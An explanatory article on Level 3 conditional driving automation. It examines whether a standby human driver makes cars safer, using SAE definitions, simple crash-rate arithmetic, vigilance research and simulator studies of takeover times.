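# Human attention in Level 3 automated driving: safety advantage or hindrance

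## What Level 3 asks of the person in the driver's seat

Level 3 automated driving, also called conditional driving automation, lets a car do all of the driving under set conditions. The person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must stay available to take over. When the system reaches one of its limits, the car issues a takeover request, and the person has several seconds to resume driving. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) reports that three carmakers (Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW) had brought such a system to market by August 2025.

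People disagree about whether this person on standby makes the car safer. Some see the person as a backup for situations the software cannot handle. Others expect that automated systems will soon make faster and better decisions than any driver, and that human involvement would then add risk. Both groups use "human attention" to refer to several quite different jobs.

### Who watches, who reacts, who brings the car to safety

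The numbered levels come from J3016, a standard that SAE International, a body of vehicle engineers, first issued in January 2014. The scale in the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). It is based on a definition of driving called the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. The task does not include choosing a destination or a route.

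At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does the rest. Adaptive cruise control slows for the vehicle ahead, for example, but the car does not react to everything, and it need not warn the driver about what it misses. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman describes the driver's job as noticing the problem unprompted and stepping in before a crash.

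At Level 3 the car performs the whole driving task, including watching the road. The person remains responsible for what SAE International calls the "fallback", which means either driving on or bringing the car to a safe stop when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. At Level 4 the car also handles the fallback.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver, all the time | The car | The car |
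| Who reacts to a sudden hazard | The driver, with or without a warning | The car | The car |
| Who brings the car to safety at the system's limits | The driver | The person, on request; sometimes the car, without a guarantee | The car |

The limits depend on the operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic the engineers designed the system for (the "operational design domain" in J3016). A Level 3 system might work only in dense motorway traffic. A Level 4 taxi might work only inside one city centre, so Level 4 doesn't mean that a car can drive everywhere.

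By definition, a car that can always reach safety by itself is Level 4, even if its maker would rather have the driver take over. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when there is a free hard shoulder. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, explained that a car that reaches safety only sometimes is still Level 3. If the failure happens on a bridge without shoulders, for example, the car may have nowhere to go.

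The levels also describe the role the designers gave the person, regardless of what the person does, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 2 is still the driver. A higher level does not mean better driving. Koopman points out that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable from a driverless taxi in practice and still count as Level 2 because the manufacturer holds a human supervisor responsible for safety.

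These definitions come from SAE International's April 2021 edition, which standards catalogues still list as the latest. That edition clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. The International Organization for Standardization published a technically equivalent text, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

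### Supervision and receptivity

Suppose a driver in a motorway traffic jam has the automation switched on and is reading a message on her phone when a crate falls off the lorry ahead.

In a Level 2 car, she has stopped doing her job. Level 2 requires supervision, which means watching the road and the system continuously to notice errors without a prompt. The car may not brake for the crate, and she can't count on an alert. Wendling used a similar example, something falling off a truck, to explain why people using Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 system, are still driving.

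In a Level 3 car, the driver has done nothing wrong, and the car has to deal with the crate. Wendling said that handing over control in a safety-critical, time-critical situation "doesn't make sense", so the car must handle the emergency first and involve the person afterwards. She added that German law already took that position.

Level 3 requires the person in the driver's seat to be receptive, meaning awake, seated and able to notice and answer a takeover request. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, follows J3016's formal definition in describing someone qualified and able to drive who is receptive both to the car's requests and to "evident" vehicle failures. Some failures may produce no request. According to *Level 3 Automated Driving*, from the American carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the driver may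 have to take over without being asked after a mechanical breakdown unrelated to the automation. A burst tyre would presumably count as evident because a person can feel it without looking up, but the sensors' failure to detect a pedestrian would not.

Much of the debate about Level 3 confuses supervision with receptivity, and even specialists do this. In the interview with Wendling, the trade editors asked whether the driver of a car with Super Cruise was the "fallback-ready user", and she had to explain that the term exists only at Level 3. A crash in which a Level 2 driver was looking at a phone shows that supervision failed, but it is weak evidence about Level 3, which doesn't rely on the driver to watch the road. Defending Level 3 on the ground that a second pair of eyes is always useful makes a similar mistake, because it assumes the driver is watching the road when the design allows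 her to watch a film.

The opposite mistake is to treat permission to look away as permission to stop paying attention altogether. Hua and colleagues list sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and driving under the influence among the misuses documented in studies of Level 3. A sleeping person is neither supervising nor receptive, so the car has lost its fallback even though it is still operating at Level 3.

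### One Level 3 trip

A driver with a motorway traffic-jam system takes the car onto the motorway herself, because the system does not work on the roads that lead there. When traffic thickens and slows, the system's operating conditions are met. Before she switches it on, she must verify that the vehicle is ready for operation and decide whether this is an appropriate moment, according to J3016's table of roles, as reproduced in Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*. When she activates the system, she stops being the driver in the standard's sense and becomes the fallback user.

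The driver looks away from the road. If all goes well, she does none of the driving for the next twenty minutes while the car stays in its lane, keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, and brakes when another cuts in.

FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) uses the worked example of a car approaching a serious crash, where emergency crews are directing all traffic off at the next exit. The system cannot follow the diversion, so the car issues a takeover request. Requests can also have more routine causes. The traffic jam may clear, which takes the car outside the system's operating conditions, or a radar sensor may fail, in which case the car slows down and keeps driving while it waits for the person in the driver's seat to take over.

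After asking the person in the driver's seat to take over, the car has to keep driving while she gets ready. The 2021 standard specifies only "at least several seconds" for this, while the UN regulation for such systems sets a minimum of ten. In that time she has to put down the phone, look up, work out what the cones and flashing lights mean, and take the wheel. Once she does, she is the driver again and can follow the diversion without the car having had to stop.

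If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, stopping at the roadside if it can and otherwise in its lane. This common term covers two outcomes that SAE International distinguishes. A "minimal risk condition" is a stable stop that a person or the automated system deliberately reaches after taking over the fallback. A "failure mitigation strategy" is a controlled stop in the car's own path, used when a Level 3 user keeps ignoring a request to take over or when a catastrophic fault has disabled the system.

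A car stopped in a live lane can look the same from outside whether its human driver stopped because a blizzard had made the road impassable or because of a heart attack. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) used that comparison to argue that a stop caused by the automation's own breakdown is still a failure, even if engineers expected such breakdowns and planned for them. If nobody responds to a takeover request, stopping is much better than driving on, but it does not guarantee safety. The dispute depends partly on how much worse a stopped car in traffic is than a hurried human takeover.

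### What a person could contribute

A person might improve on the automation in three ways. The most familiar is noticing an error that the car has missed, and braking or steering without being asked. Level 3 does not depend on this as Level 2 does, but a driver who happens to be looking could still intervene, because carmakers are designing Level 3 features that drivers can override, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

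Level 3 is designed around the person responding to takeover requests, which the car issues when it detects that it needs help.

The last is helping from a distance, which belongs mostly to driverless cars. In Wendling's example, a double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and going round it means crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car stops and signals a fleet centre. If someone there sends instructions and the car performs the manoeuvre itself, this is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4. Steering the car past with a joystick is remote driving, and J3016 then classes the car as Level 3 because a human is doing the driving when the system cannot. Remote assistance has since become an occupation that needs training standards, and in August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, published guidance on training, qualifying and assessing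 remote assistants (AVSC, 2026). The guidance is for developers and fleet operators of Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, and also covers interface design and the assistants' own well-being.

### The two views

The best argument for keeping a person in the loop is that designers cannot foresee everything that happens on a road. Automation works well in situations like those its designers prepared for, but a person can apply general knowledge to the others, such as a police officer waving cars the wrong way round a junction. She also has different weaknesses from the software, so the two are less likely to fail at the same time for the same reason. By this reasoning, a standby driver who is in the car anyway can only add safety, because the car avoids stopping in traffic if she answers a request to take over, and stops as it would have done without her if she does not.

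The opposing view rejects that last step. A person with access to the controls can override a car that was right, or grab the wheel when she only partly understands what is happening. Good automation makes this worse, because it leaves her with less practice and less reason to stay alert. Koopman imagines a Level 2 car that has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, and doubts that any supervisor would be ready to brake at the thousandth. If systems keep improving, their remaining errors will become too rare and too quick for a person to catch, while her own mistakes stay as common as before. Her presence may also tempt a manufacturer to leave out the guaranteed safe stop, since there is somebody to hand over to. SAE International's J3016 accepts part of this argument. It allows a Level 4 system to bar its user from taking over, expressly "in order to reduce crash risk".

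There is evidence for both views when they are stated this generally, because each is plausible for some of the contributions and doubtful for others. Koopman's stop signs are evidence against relying on people to notice errors. They are much weaker evidence about a person who gets a loud alarm and ten seconds to respond, and almost none about an assistant in a fleet centre advising a car that has already stopped. Both views therefore need to be tested separately for each contribution. For noticing errors, the evidence has to show how often people catch a real error in time and how often they interfere with a car that was driving correctly. For answering requests, the test should compare the takeovers people actually manage with the stop the car would have made alone. For remote assistance, there may be little hurry, and what matters is whether the advice is right and whether the car can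 safely wait for it.

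## When adding a person lowers risk and when it raises it

In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that once a system is many times safer than a person, adding a person has only a limited effect on safety, and that the effect "could be negative". He was answering a question about drivers' vigilance from Lex Fridman, an MIT researcher whose group had been filming people as they used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Musk said the question would soon be moot.

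Musk compared the driver to a lift operator, who used to move the lift between floors with a lever. He argued that automatic lifts are much safer, and that putting an operator with a lever back in one would now be dangerous. He thought driving might reach the same point by the end of 2019, and said he would be "shocked" if human intervention was not reducing safety by 2020 at the latest.

Tesla began rolling out version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its most capable Level 2 system, in November 2026, and drivers must still watch the road at all times, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Tesla tells customers in its owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, "You are driving Model 3 at all times." A cabin camera checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take over. A driver who keeps ignoring the warnings loses the system for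 the rest of the trip, and five of these "strikeouts" suspend it for a week. Tesla also warns in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal.

Later dates have slipped too. In April 2026, Musk said customers would "probably" get an unsupervised version in the fourth quarter. By October, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, was talking about the second quarter of 2027. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that even then, owners could use it only by adding their cars to Robotaxi, Tesla's taxi service, and only inside the areas it covers.

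Musk was wrong about the year, but that doesn't refute his argument. Tesla may require supervision for legal reasons, whether or not it makes the cars safer. Musk also qualified his argument in 2019, saying that monitoring the driver makes sense while the system is no more reliable than a human but doesn't help much once the system is dramatically better. He suggested that before drivers could stop watching, a car might need to be 200 or 300% safer than a person, measured in incidents per mile, and the data should show that human monitoring makes no material difference.

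The second half of that standard is harder to meet. Comparing the car with a human driver does not show whether the car with a supervisor is safer than the car alone, and neither do Tesla's published figures. In October 2026 the company reported one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged, about nine times the distance it estimates for the average American driver. Nobody has independently audited these numbers, and they describe the car and its supervisor together. According to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was active in the last five seconds, even if the driver had already retaken control. Tesla can therefore count a crash that the driver failed to prevent in the same way as one that she caused by grabbing the wheel.

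Unsupervised driving could provide the missing comparison, but Tesla has little of it. Its Robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News. At the supervised rate, about 0.3 major collisions would be expected over that distance, far too few for a comparison. The taxis also mostly drive on slower and simpler routes.

### Weighing catches against wrong interventions

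A little arithmetic makes Musk's claim precise. Suppose a car driving alone fails in a share *q* of demanding situations, meaning moments when a wrong move could cause a crash, such as when a cyclist swerves round a parked van. A person watching the road catches a share *c* of those failures in time. For simplicity, every failure that nobody catches ends in a crash.

The person also makes mistakes. In the remaining share 1 − *q* of situations, the car acts correctly, but she intervenes anyway in a share *w* of them, perhaps by braking hard for a shadow. A share *k* of these wrong interventions ends in a crash.

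Without the person, the crash rate is *q*. With her, it is

*q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)·*w*·*k*

The first term covers the failures she misses and the second covers the crashes she causes. She lowers the total only if

*q*·*c* > (1 − *q*)·*w*·*k*

Suppose she catches half of the car's failures (*c* = 0.5), intervenes wrongly in one situation in a hundred (*w* = 0.01), and causes a crash in one in fifty of those wrong interventions (*k* = 0.02). These values are illustrative, not measured. The table gives crashes per 10,000 demanding situations.

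| The car alone fails in | Crashes without the person | Failures she misses | Crashes she causes | Total with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50 | about 2 | about 52 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 4 | 2 | about 2 | about 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | about 2 | about 2.5 |

The same person, with the same care and skill, prevents nearly half of the crashes with the weakest car but makes crashes two and a half times as common with the best one. Adding the person neither raises nor lowers the risk at a failure rate near 1 in 2,500.

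The number of crashes she causes barely changes as the car improves, because the car already handles almost every situation correctly, and those are the situations in which she can interfere. The number she can prevent is limited by the number of times the car fails, which keeps shrinking. With these values of *w* and *k*, once the car fails in fewer than about 1 in 5,000 situations, even a person who caught every failure would do more harm than good.

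Musk's conclusion follows if *q* keeps falling and the other quantities stay the same, but his threshold does not, because the inequality does not include the crash rate of a person driving alone. A car three times safer than the average driver could still benefit from supervision if the supervisor reliably caught its errors and rarely interfered otherwise. The lift is an easy case because an operator with a lever has many chances to stop between floors by mistake and few failures to catch.

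The calculation treats all crashes as equally bad, but a car that fails to see a lorry across its path will probably do more damage than a driver who brakes for nothing and gets hit from behind. Multiplying each side by its average harm per crash would correct for this. The calculation also ignores wrong interventions on quiet, undemanding roads. Including them would make adding a person look riskier.

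### How many failures a person catches

The table holds *c* fixed while the car improves, which is probably too generous to the person. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reason, drawn from industrial plants. When engineers automate most of a process, the operator is left with the tasks the engineers could not automate, and must also watch a machine that almost never goes wrong.

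Bainbridge considered it "humanly impossible" for an operator to keep watching an automated system for rare faults. She drew on vigilance experiments from the 1940s, in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Skills also fade, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Since something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator has to act, the operator then needs to be more skilled than average. The last irony Bainbridge described was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

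In the inequality, *c* may therefore fall together with *q*. If *c* stays the same but the person catches only a tenth of the failures instead of half, the break-even point moves from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 500, so she starts to add risk while the car is still fairly unreliable.

In 2012 Google let several employees use its automated Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute and told them to pay attention all the time. Cameras in the cars filmed one employee turning right round to look for a phone charger on the back seat. Google decided to develop only cars that need no human intervention. Hod Lipson and Melba Kurman, who tell this story in Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, argue that people and software should not take turns at the wheel. They compare this arrangement to the classic management error of dividing a critical task between two people, each of whom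 may assume that the other will deal with a problem. The group was too small to show how often drivers in general miss a failure, but some of the employees stopped watching despite a clear warning.

Banks, Shaw and Large share much the same worry but draw the opposite lesson. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a literature review on partly automated cars, they conclude that designers must keep the driver involved at all times. They accept that people are bad at sustained vigilance, that drivers come to trust a system that behaves consistently, and that automation will bring its full benefits only when the driver has no part in driving. But hardware and software will sometimes fail, they argue, so until then the driver remains vital and designers have a moral duty to support her. Their conclusion is better read as a demand on designers than as a prediction that drivers will stay alert. Level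 3 satisfies neither side, since it lets the driver disengage but still relies on her later.

### Hancock, de Winter and the limits of vigilance

How bad people are at monitoring is disputed. In *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles* (2019), the human factors researcher Hancock considered people "magnificently disqualified" for staying attentive and then taking over. He was asking what would change as the kind of technology that already runs lifts, escalators and airport trams moved into private cars. One of his main concerns was who is responsible when such a system performs imperfectly.

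De Winter replied that this overstated the dangers and left out the benefits. He argued that automation causes some new crashes but prevents others, and that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, mostly through human error. A driver who overlooks a stationary obstacle while driving manually will hit it, but if the car is driving, the same lapse leads to a crash only when the automation fails at the same moment.

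That point concerns the first term of the crash rate above, the failures that both the car and the person miss. It is a good argument for automation over manual driving, but it doesn't settle whether an automated car should keep the person, because it leaves out the crashes the person causes by intervening.

De Winter also challenged the vigilance experiments. In the best known of them, people watched a light move around a circle of 100 lights and had to notice when it skipped a step, which a blink can hide. He cited a 1963 study in which people listened for a slightly louder hiss for 100 minutes. They missed about 70% of the signals when the difference was 0.6 decibels and about 1% when it was 2.1 decibels. He concluded that people can stay on watch for a long time if the signal stands out.

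De Winter's objection seems right, and it weakens Bainbridge's claim of impossibility. But it applies more strongly to the fallback user at Level 3 than to the supervisor at Level 2. The supervisor often has to notice that the car is not braking for a pedestrian, and for the first second or two, a car that will brake late looks the same as one that won't brake at all. By the time the failure is obvious, she may have no time left to act. The fallback user responds to a takeover request, which the carmaker can make as loud as it likes.

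De Winter preferred to improve the sensors and software so that the same crash would not happen to anyone else. He did not think keeping drivers alert was the real solution. He expected automation to cause a growing share of the remaining crashes as cars improved, which is close to the pattern in the table. In his reply to de Winter and the other commentators, Hancock saw general agreement despite differences over specifics. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) continued the discussion of pitfalls. In shared control, the person and the automation act on the steering or pedals together, while in traded control they take turns, as they do at Level 3.

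### Different blind spots

The best reply to Musk is that *c*, the share of the car's failures that a person catches, depends on whether the person and the car have trouble with the same things. Even an average driver can have a high *c* if the car's remaining errors are obvious to a human.

Suppose a car fails in 10 out of 10,000 situations, five of them in fog and five at junctions where a police officer is directing traffic. In fog, the driver sees little more than the cameras do and catches one failure in ten. At the junctions, she understands the officer's gestures and catches nine in ten. She prevents five crashes and, with *w* and *k* as before, causes about two. That leaves seven crashes instead of ten, so adding her lowers the risk.

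If the engineers then improve the software so that the car can read hand signals, the five fog failures remain. The driver prevents half a crash on average and causes two, so the total rises from 5 to 6.5. If they fix the fog failures instead, the five failures at junctions remain. The driver prevents 4.5 of those crashes and still causes two, so the total falls from 5 to 2.5. The car's failure rate is the same in both cases, so whether the driver raises or lowers the risk depends on which failures remain.

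It is hard to say which of these is more realistic. Engineers work on the failures they know about, and they find some of them through human interventions. Musk told Fridman that when a driver takes over from Autopilot, Tesla's systems check whether she did it for convenience or because something was going wrong. If this works, the failures that people catch easily will tend to disappear first and *c* will drop. But the events that no designer foresaw may remain, and *c* could be high for those. The formula can't show which case is more realistic. That would take a record of a car's remaining failures, with a judgement of whether an ordinary driver would have caught each one.

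### Making wrong interventions rarer or less harmful

Musk's argument also assumes that the person's mistakes stay as frequent and dangerous as ever, but designers have some control over both. Bainbridge discussed ways for machines to counteract human error, from simple interlocks to computer checks, and generally preferred checking the effect of an action to prescribing how to perform it. A car might, for example, block a steering movement into another lane only when that lane is occupied.

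If a better design filtered out nine in ten wrong interventions, the break-even point would move from about 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 25,000. The filter would sometimes block a correct intervention, too. If that reduced the share of failures the driver catches from 50% to 40%, the break-even point would still be near 1 in 20,000, so the filter would be well worth adding to a reliable car. In a car that fails once in a hundred situations, it would raise the risk, because the missed failures would add ten crashes per 10,000 situations and the filter would prevent fewer than two.

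Existing controls give drivers many ways to make mistakes. A driver can switch off Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by braking, pressing a button on the wheel or turning the wheel with some force. Tesla also warns that the car may not brake for obstacles if the driver presses the accelerator while the system is driving.

In November 2026 Tesla introduced Automatic Collision Evasion, which works in the other direction. A recent Tesla can now switch on supervised self-driving by itself when the driver is not attentive enough, for instance because she is reaching for something on the back seat, or when she may have switched the system off by accident. Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »* describes the function from the release notes, so how well it works is unknown. If it works, an accidental takeover is less likely to end in a crash, which lowers *k*. It also creates a new risk that the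 car will override a driver who was right.

Knowing whether any of this works requires counting wrong interventions, and carmakers may not be looking for them. Musk told Fridman that "all input is error," meaning that Tesla should treat every action by the driver as a sign of something the car should have done better. That rule is sensible for improving software, but it doesn't work for evaluating drivers because it has no category for a driver who intervened when the car was right. Experiments have measured both missed failures and wrong interventions, and carmakers' records would need to separate them too.

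At Level 3, the person may look away from the road. Suppose she watches it a tenth of the time and can intervene, rightly or wrongly, only while she is watching. Both sides of the inequality then shrink to a tenth, so her effect on safety is a tenth as large but has the same sign. Permission to look away therefore does not by itself turn a helpful person into a harmful one. It would do so if her judgement after glancing up were worse than if she had been watching all along, which seems likely. Bainbridge pointed out that people in control build up a picture of what is happening and what will happen next, and that someone who has to act quickly without that picture can use only minimal information.

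### Evidence from people working with AI

Studies outside driving offer some support for Musk's general claim. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make it worse when the AI was better. The losses were clearest in tasks that involved making a decision, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something.

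One plausible explanation is that a person who is good at a task can also tell when to overrule the machine, while a person who is worse than the machine often overrules it at the wrong moment. In the terms used above, the second kind of person has a low *c* and a high *w*. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study with a similar outcome, in which computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

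The direction of the result probably carries over to driving, but its size does not. In a typical experiment, a participant sees the AI's recommendation and then gives the final answer in every case. A supervising driver lets nearly all of the car's decisions pass, and a Level 3 user doesn't see most of them. The experiments also mostly measure average accuracy, whereas road safety depends on rare failures with severe consequences. A person who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having if she prevented the worst crashes. Participants also usually have time to think, while a driver may have only a second or two, which puts the driver at a disadvantage.

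The finding applies least to takeover requests. In the experiments, the AI could always give its own answer, and people could make that answer worse. A Level 3 car requests a takeover when it has reached its limits, and if the driver doesn't take over, it can only stop.

### Handing over or stopping at once

A takeover request therefore needs its own test. Once the car has detected a problem, it can ask the person to drive and keep going while it waits, or it can start a minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. Let *r* be the chance that she responds, *a* the risk of a crash after she takes over, *b* the risk if she does not respond, and *s* the risk of stopping at once. Handing over is safer only if

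*r*·*a* + (1 − *r*)·*b* < *s*

Here are two cases, again with illustrative numbers. In the first, the car is in the middle lane of a fast motorway without a hard shoulder, approaching roadworks it cannot get through. Stopping there is dangerous, so *s* is 50 crashes per 10,000 requests. A takeover leads to 10. If nobody responds, the car stops later and closer to the roadworks, which leads to 80. With a 95% chance of a response, handing over gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 80 = 13.5 crashes, well below the 50 from stopping immediately.

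In the second case, a sensor fails in a slow traffic jam beside an empty hard shoulder. The car can pull over immediately with a crash risk of 2 per 10,000. The person has been watching a film and would have to take over in dense traffic, where her risk is again 10 per 10,000. If she does not respond, the car pulls over a little later, when it can sense less of its surroundings, and the risk is 5 per 10,000. With a 95% chance that she responds, handing over gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75 crashes per 10,000, almost five times the risk of pulling over immediately.

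In the motorway case, handing over would be safer as long as more than about 43% of people responded. In the traffic jam, no response rate would make handing over safer, because a takeover is riskier than the stop even if everyone responds. Better alarms would not help there, because they raise *r* but leave *a* above *s*.

The argument that a standby driver can only add safety depends on two assumptions that can be false: that *b* equals *s*, meaning an ignored request adds no risk, and that *a* is smaller than *s*. While the car waits for a response, it has to keep driving in whatever condition made it ask for help, which can make *b* larger than *s*. The delay can also make *b* smaller than *s* if the car uses it to slow down gently or get past a bridge.

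Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on the regulation of automated driving, considers this wait one of the major technological challenges of Level 3. He told Reuters, in a February 2026 report carried by TimesLIVE, that it would last at least six seconds and probably much more, and that it would make more sense to offer Level 4 under conditions broad enough to be useful. His point also bears on *s*. A car that can drive safely for another ten seconds with a fault has some of the abilities it needs to find a good place to stop, and as the stop improves, there are fewer situations in which the person is the safer option.

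Bainbridge reached a similar rule for factories. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. The hard cases are processes that can't stop and that somebody must therefore stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight. Lipson and Kurman use Air France Flight 447 as a warning about handovers. In 2009 its autopilot shut down unexpectedly in icing conditions, the crew made a series of errors, and all 228 people on board died. The crash is evidence that *a* can be high even for professionals, but it is a limited guide to cars because the crew had no equivalent of *s*, which a car usually has.

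For an ordinary driver, *a* depends heavily on how much time she has to prepare. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Traffic is easier to read than a chemical plant, but ten seconds is very short by comparison. A car approaching the end of its permitted stretch of motorway can give the driver several minutes' notice, so she can put her things away and watch the traffic before she takes the wheel. It can't give that notice after a sensor failure, so handing control to the same driver may lower risk at the motorway exit but raise it after the fault.

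## Experiments on taking back control

Handing control to the driver is safer than stopping at once only if *r*, the chance that the driver responds to the takeover request, is high enough and *a*, the crash risk after a takeover, is low enough. Researchers can't stage emergencies on a public motorway to measure *r* and *a*, so most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, with a smaller amount from real cars.

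### How a takeover experiment works

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical experiment at Delft University of Technology. Each of 57 drivers wore gaze-tracking glasses and sat in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and three large screens. While the simulated car drove itself along a two-lane motorway with a 100 km/h limit, the driver did a memory task in which a blue box jumped around a display. In the hardest version, the driver had to press a button whenever the box returned to where it had been two moves earlier.

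Between 30 and 60 seconds into the session, three beeps and a message on the windscreen told the driver to take over. The car was seven seconds, or about 190 metres, from a crash ahead. The driver had to change lanes to get past it, then hand control back. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task.

Other experiments use different tasks and deadlines. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study of attention and takeover success, drivers read a text on a side screen and had eight seconds to respond. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the seat reclined to 45 degrees, some drivers were allowed to sleep, and the deadline was 30 seconds.

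Researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request, but they disagree about when it ends. The end point may be when the driver looks at the road, puts her hands on the wheel, presses a button, or first steers or brakes deliberately. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, for example, it was a button press. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the first conscious control input. Researchers usually take this to be turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

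The choice of measure affects the findings as well as the times reported. Putting the hands back on the wheel is close to a reflex, and the time it takes hardly changes between situations. The time to the first deliberate input varies much more because the driver must first decide what to do.

Researchers then judge how well the driver performs, for example by how sharply she steers, how hard she brakes and how close she comes to a collision. The review found 38 such indicators and no agreed standard. Some of them conflict. A driver who slams on the brakes scores well on distance from the obstacle ahead, but the car behind may hit her.

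### How long drivers take

Most early experiments used emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, thought this neglected a more common situation, a car asking its driver to take over because an exit is coming up. They had 26 drivers use a simulated automated car, sometimes while reading a newspaper and sometimes while monitoring the system. The requests to take over came without hazards or time pressure.

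Drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The car was travelling at 70 mph, so it covered about 60 metres before the fastest takeover and about 800 metres before the slowest. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

The driver who took 25.7 seconds may not have needed that long. Drivers with no reason to hurry may finish what they are reading first, and Eriksson and Stanton's times were much longer than those in the emergency studies. The range of times still matters to designers. Stanton argued that cars should accommodate the full range of drivers, not only the average one. Eriksson warned that a deadline of about seven seconds, borrowed from emergency experiments, could make people swerve or brake harshly when there was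 no emergency.

The largest pooled estimate of takeover time is much shorter. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, cited in Liang and colleagues' review, found a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in that time. The means of individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall mean is a poor guide to how long any particular handover will take.

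Slow drivers are also easy to miss in an average, because takeover times have a long right tail. In one experiment summarised in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for reaction times, about 8% would take more than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten. For the younger drivers in the same experiment, who averaged 3.61 seconds, the shares would be about 5% and just under 1%. These are rough estimates, and the request was not urgent, but they show why *r* has no meaning without a deadline.

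Takeovers in real cars seem even faster. The review cites 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds. Those cases probably involved trained test drivers who were watching the road, which would make them a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over.

### What makes a takeover slower or faster

Drivers take over somewhat more slowly when they have more warning. Wu and colleagues (2024), whose results appear in the review, gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds before the car reached its limit. The mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. With 15 seconds' notice instead of 3, drivers took only about a second longer to act, which left them about 12 seconds to deal with the situation instead of one.

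This remaining time seems to be the main benefit of an early request. Liang and colleagues took ten studies that had recommended how much notice to give drivers and subtracted the takeover time from each recommendation. On average, drivers acted after 2.65 seconds and had another 6 seconds left. Even that may be too little, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended notice was at least as long as the longest the researchers had tested.

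Giving drivers more notice before they must take back control stops helping at some point. Wan and Wu (2018) tested notice periods of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, while in another study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the outcome, which in their account includes comfort and efficiency, first improves with more time and then declines. For safety alone, the studies they cite point to a levelling-off more than a decline.

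The driver's activity before a takeover matters most when it occupies her hands. The 2019 meta-analysis linked handheld devices with slower responses, presumably because the driver has to put the device down before she can steer. Talking on the phone made much less difference. Körber and colleagues (2016) found that it added at most about 0.4 seconds, and in one condition older drivers were slightly faster while talking.

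Traffic had a larger effect in the same experiment. Younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on an almost empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Older drivers took 2.41 and 3.41 seconds. Dense traffic added about a second because a driver who wants to change lanes has to find a gap first. This delay is a drawback for Level 3, because carmakers have designed some of these systems specifically for traffic jams.

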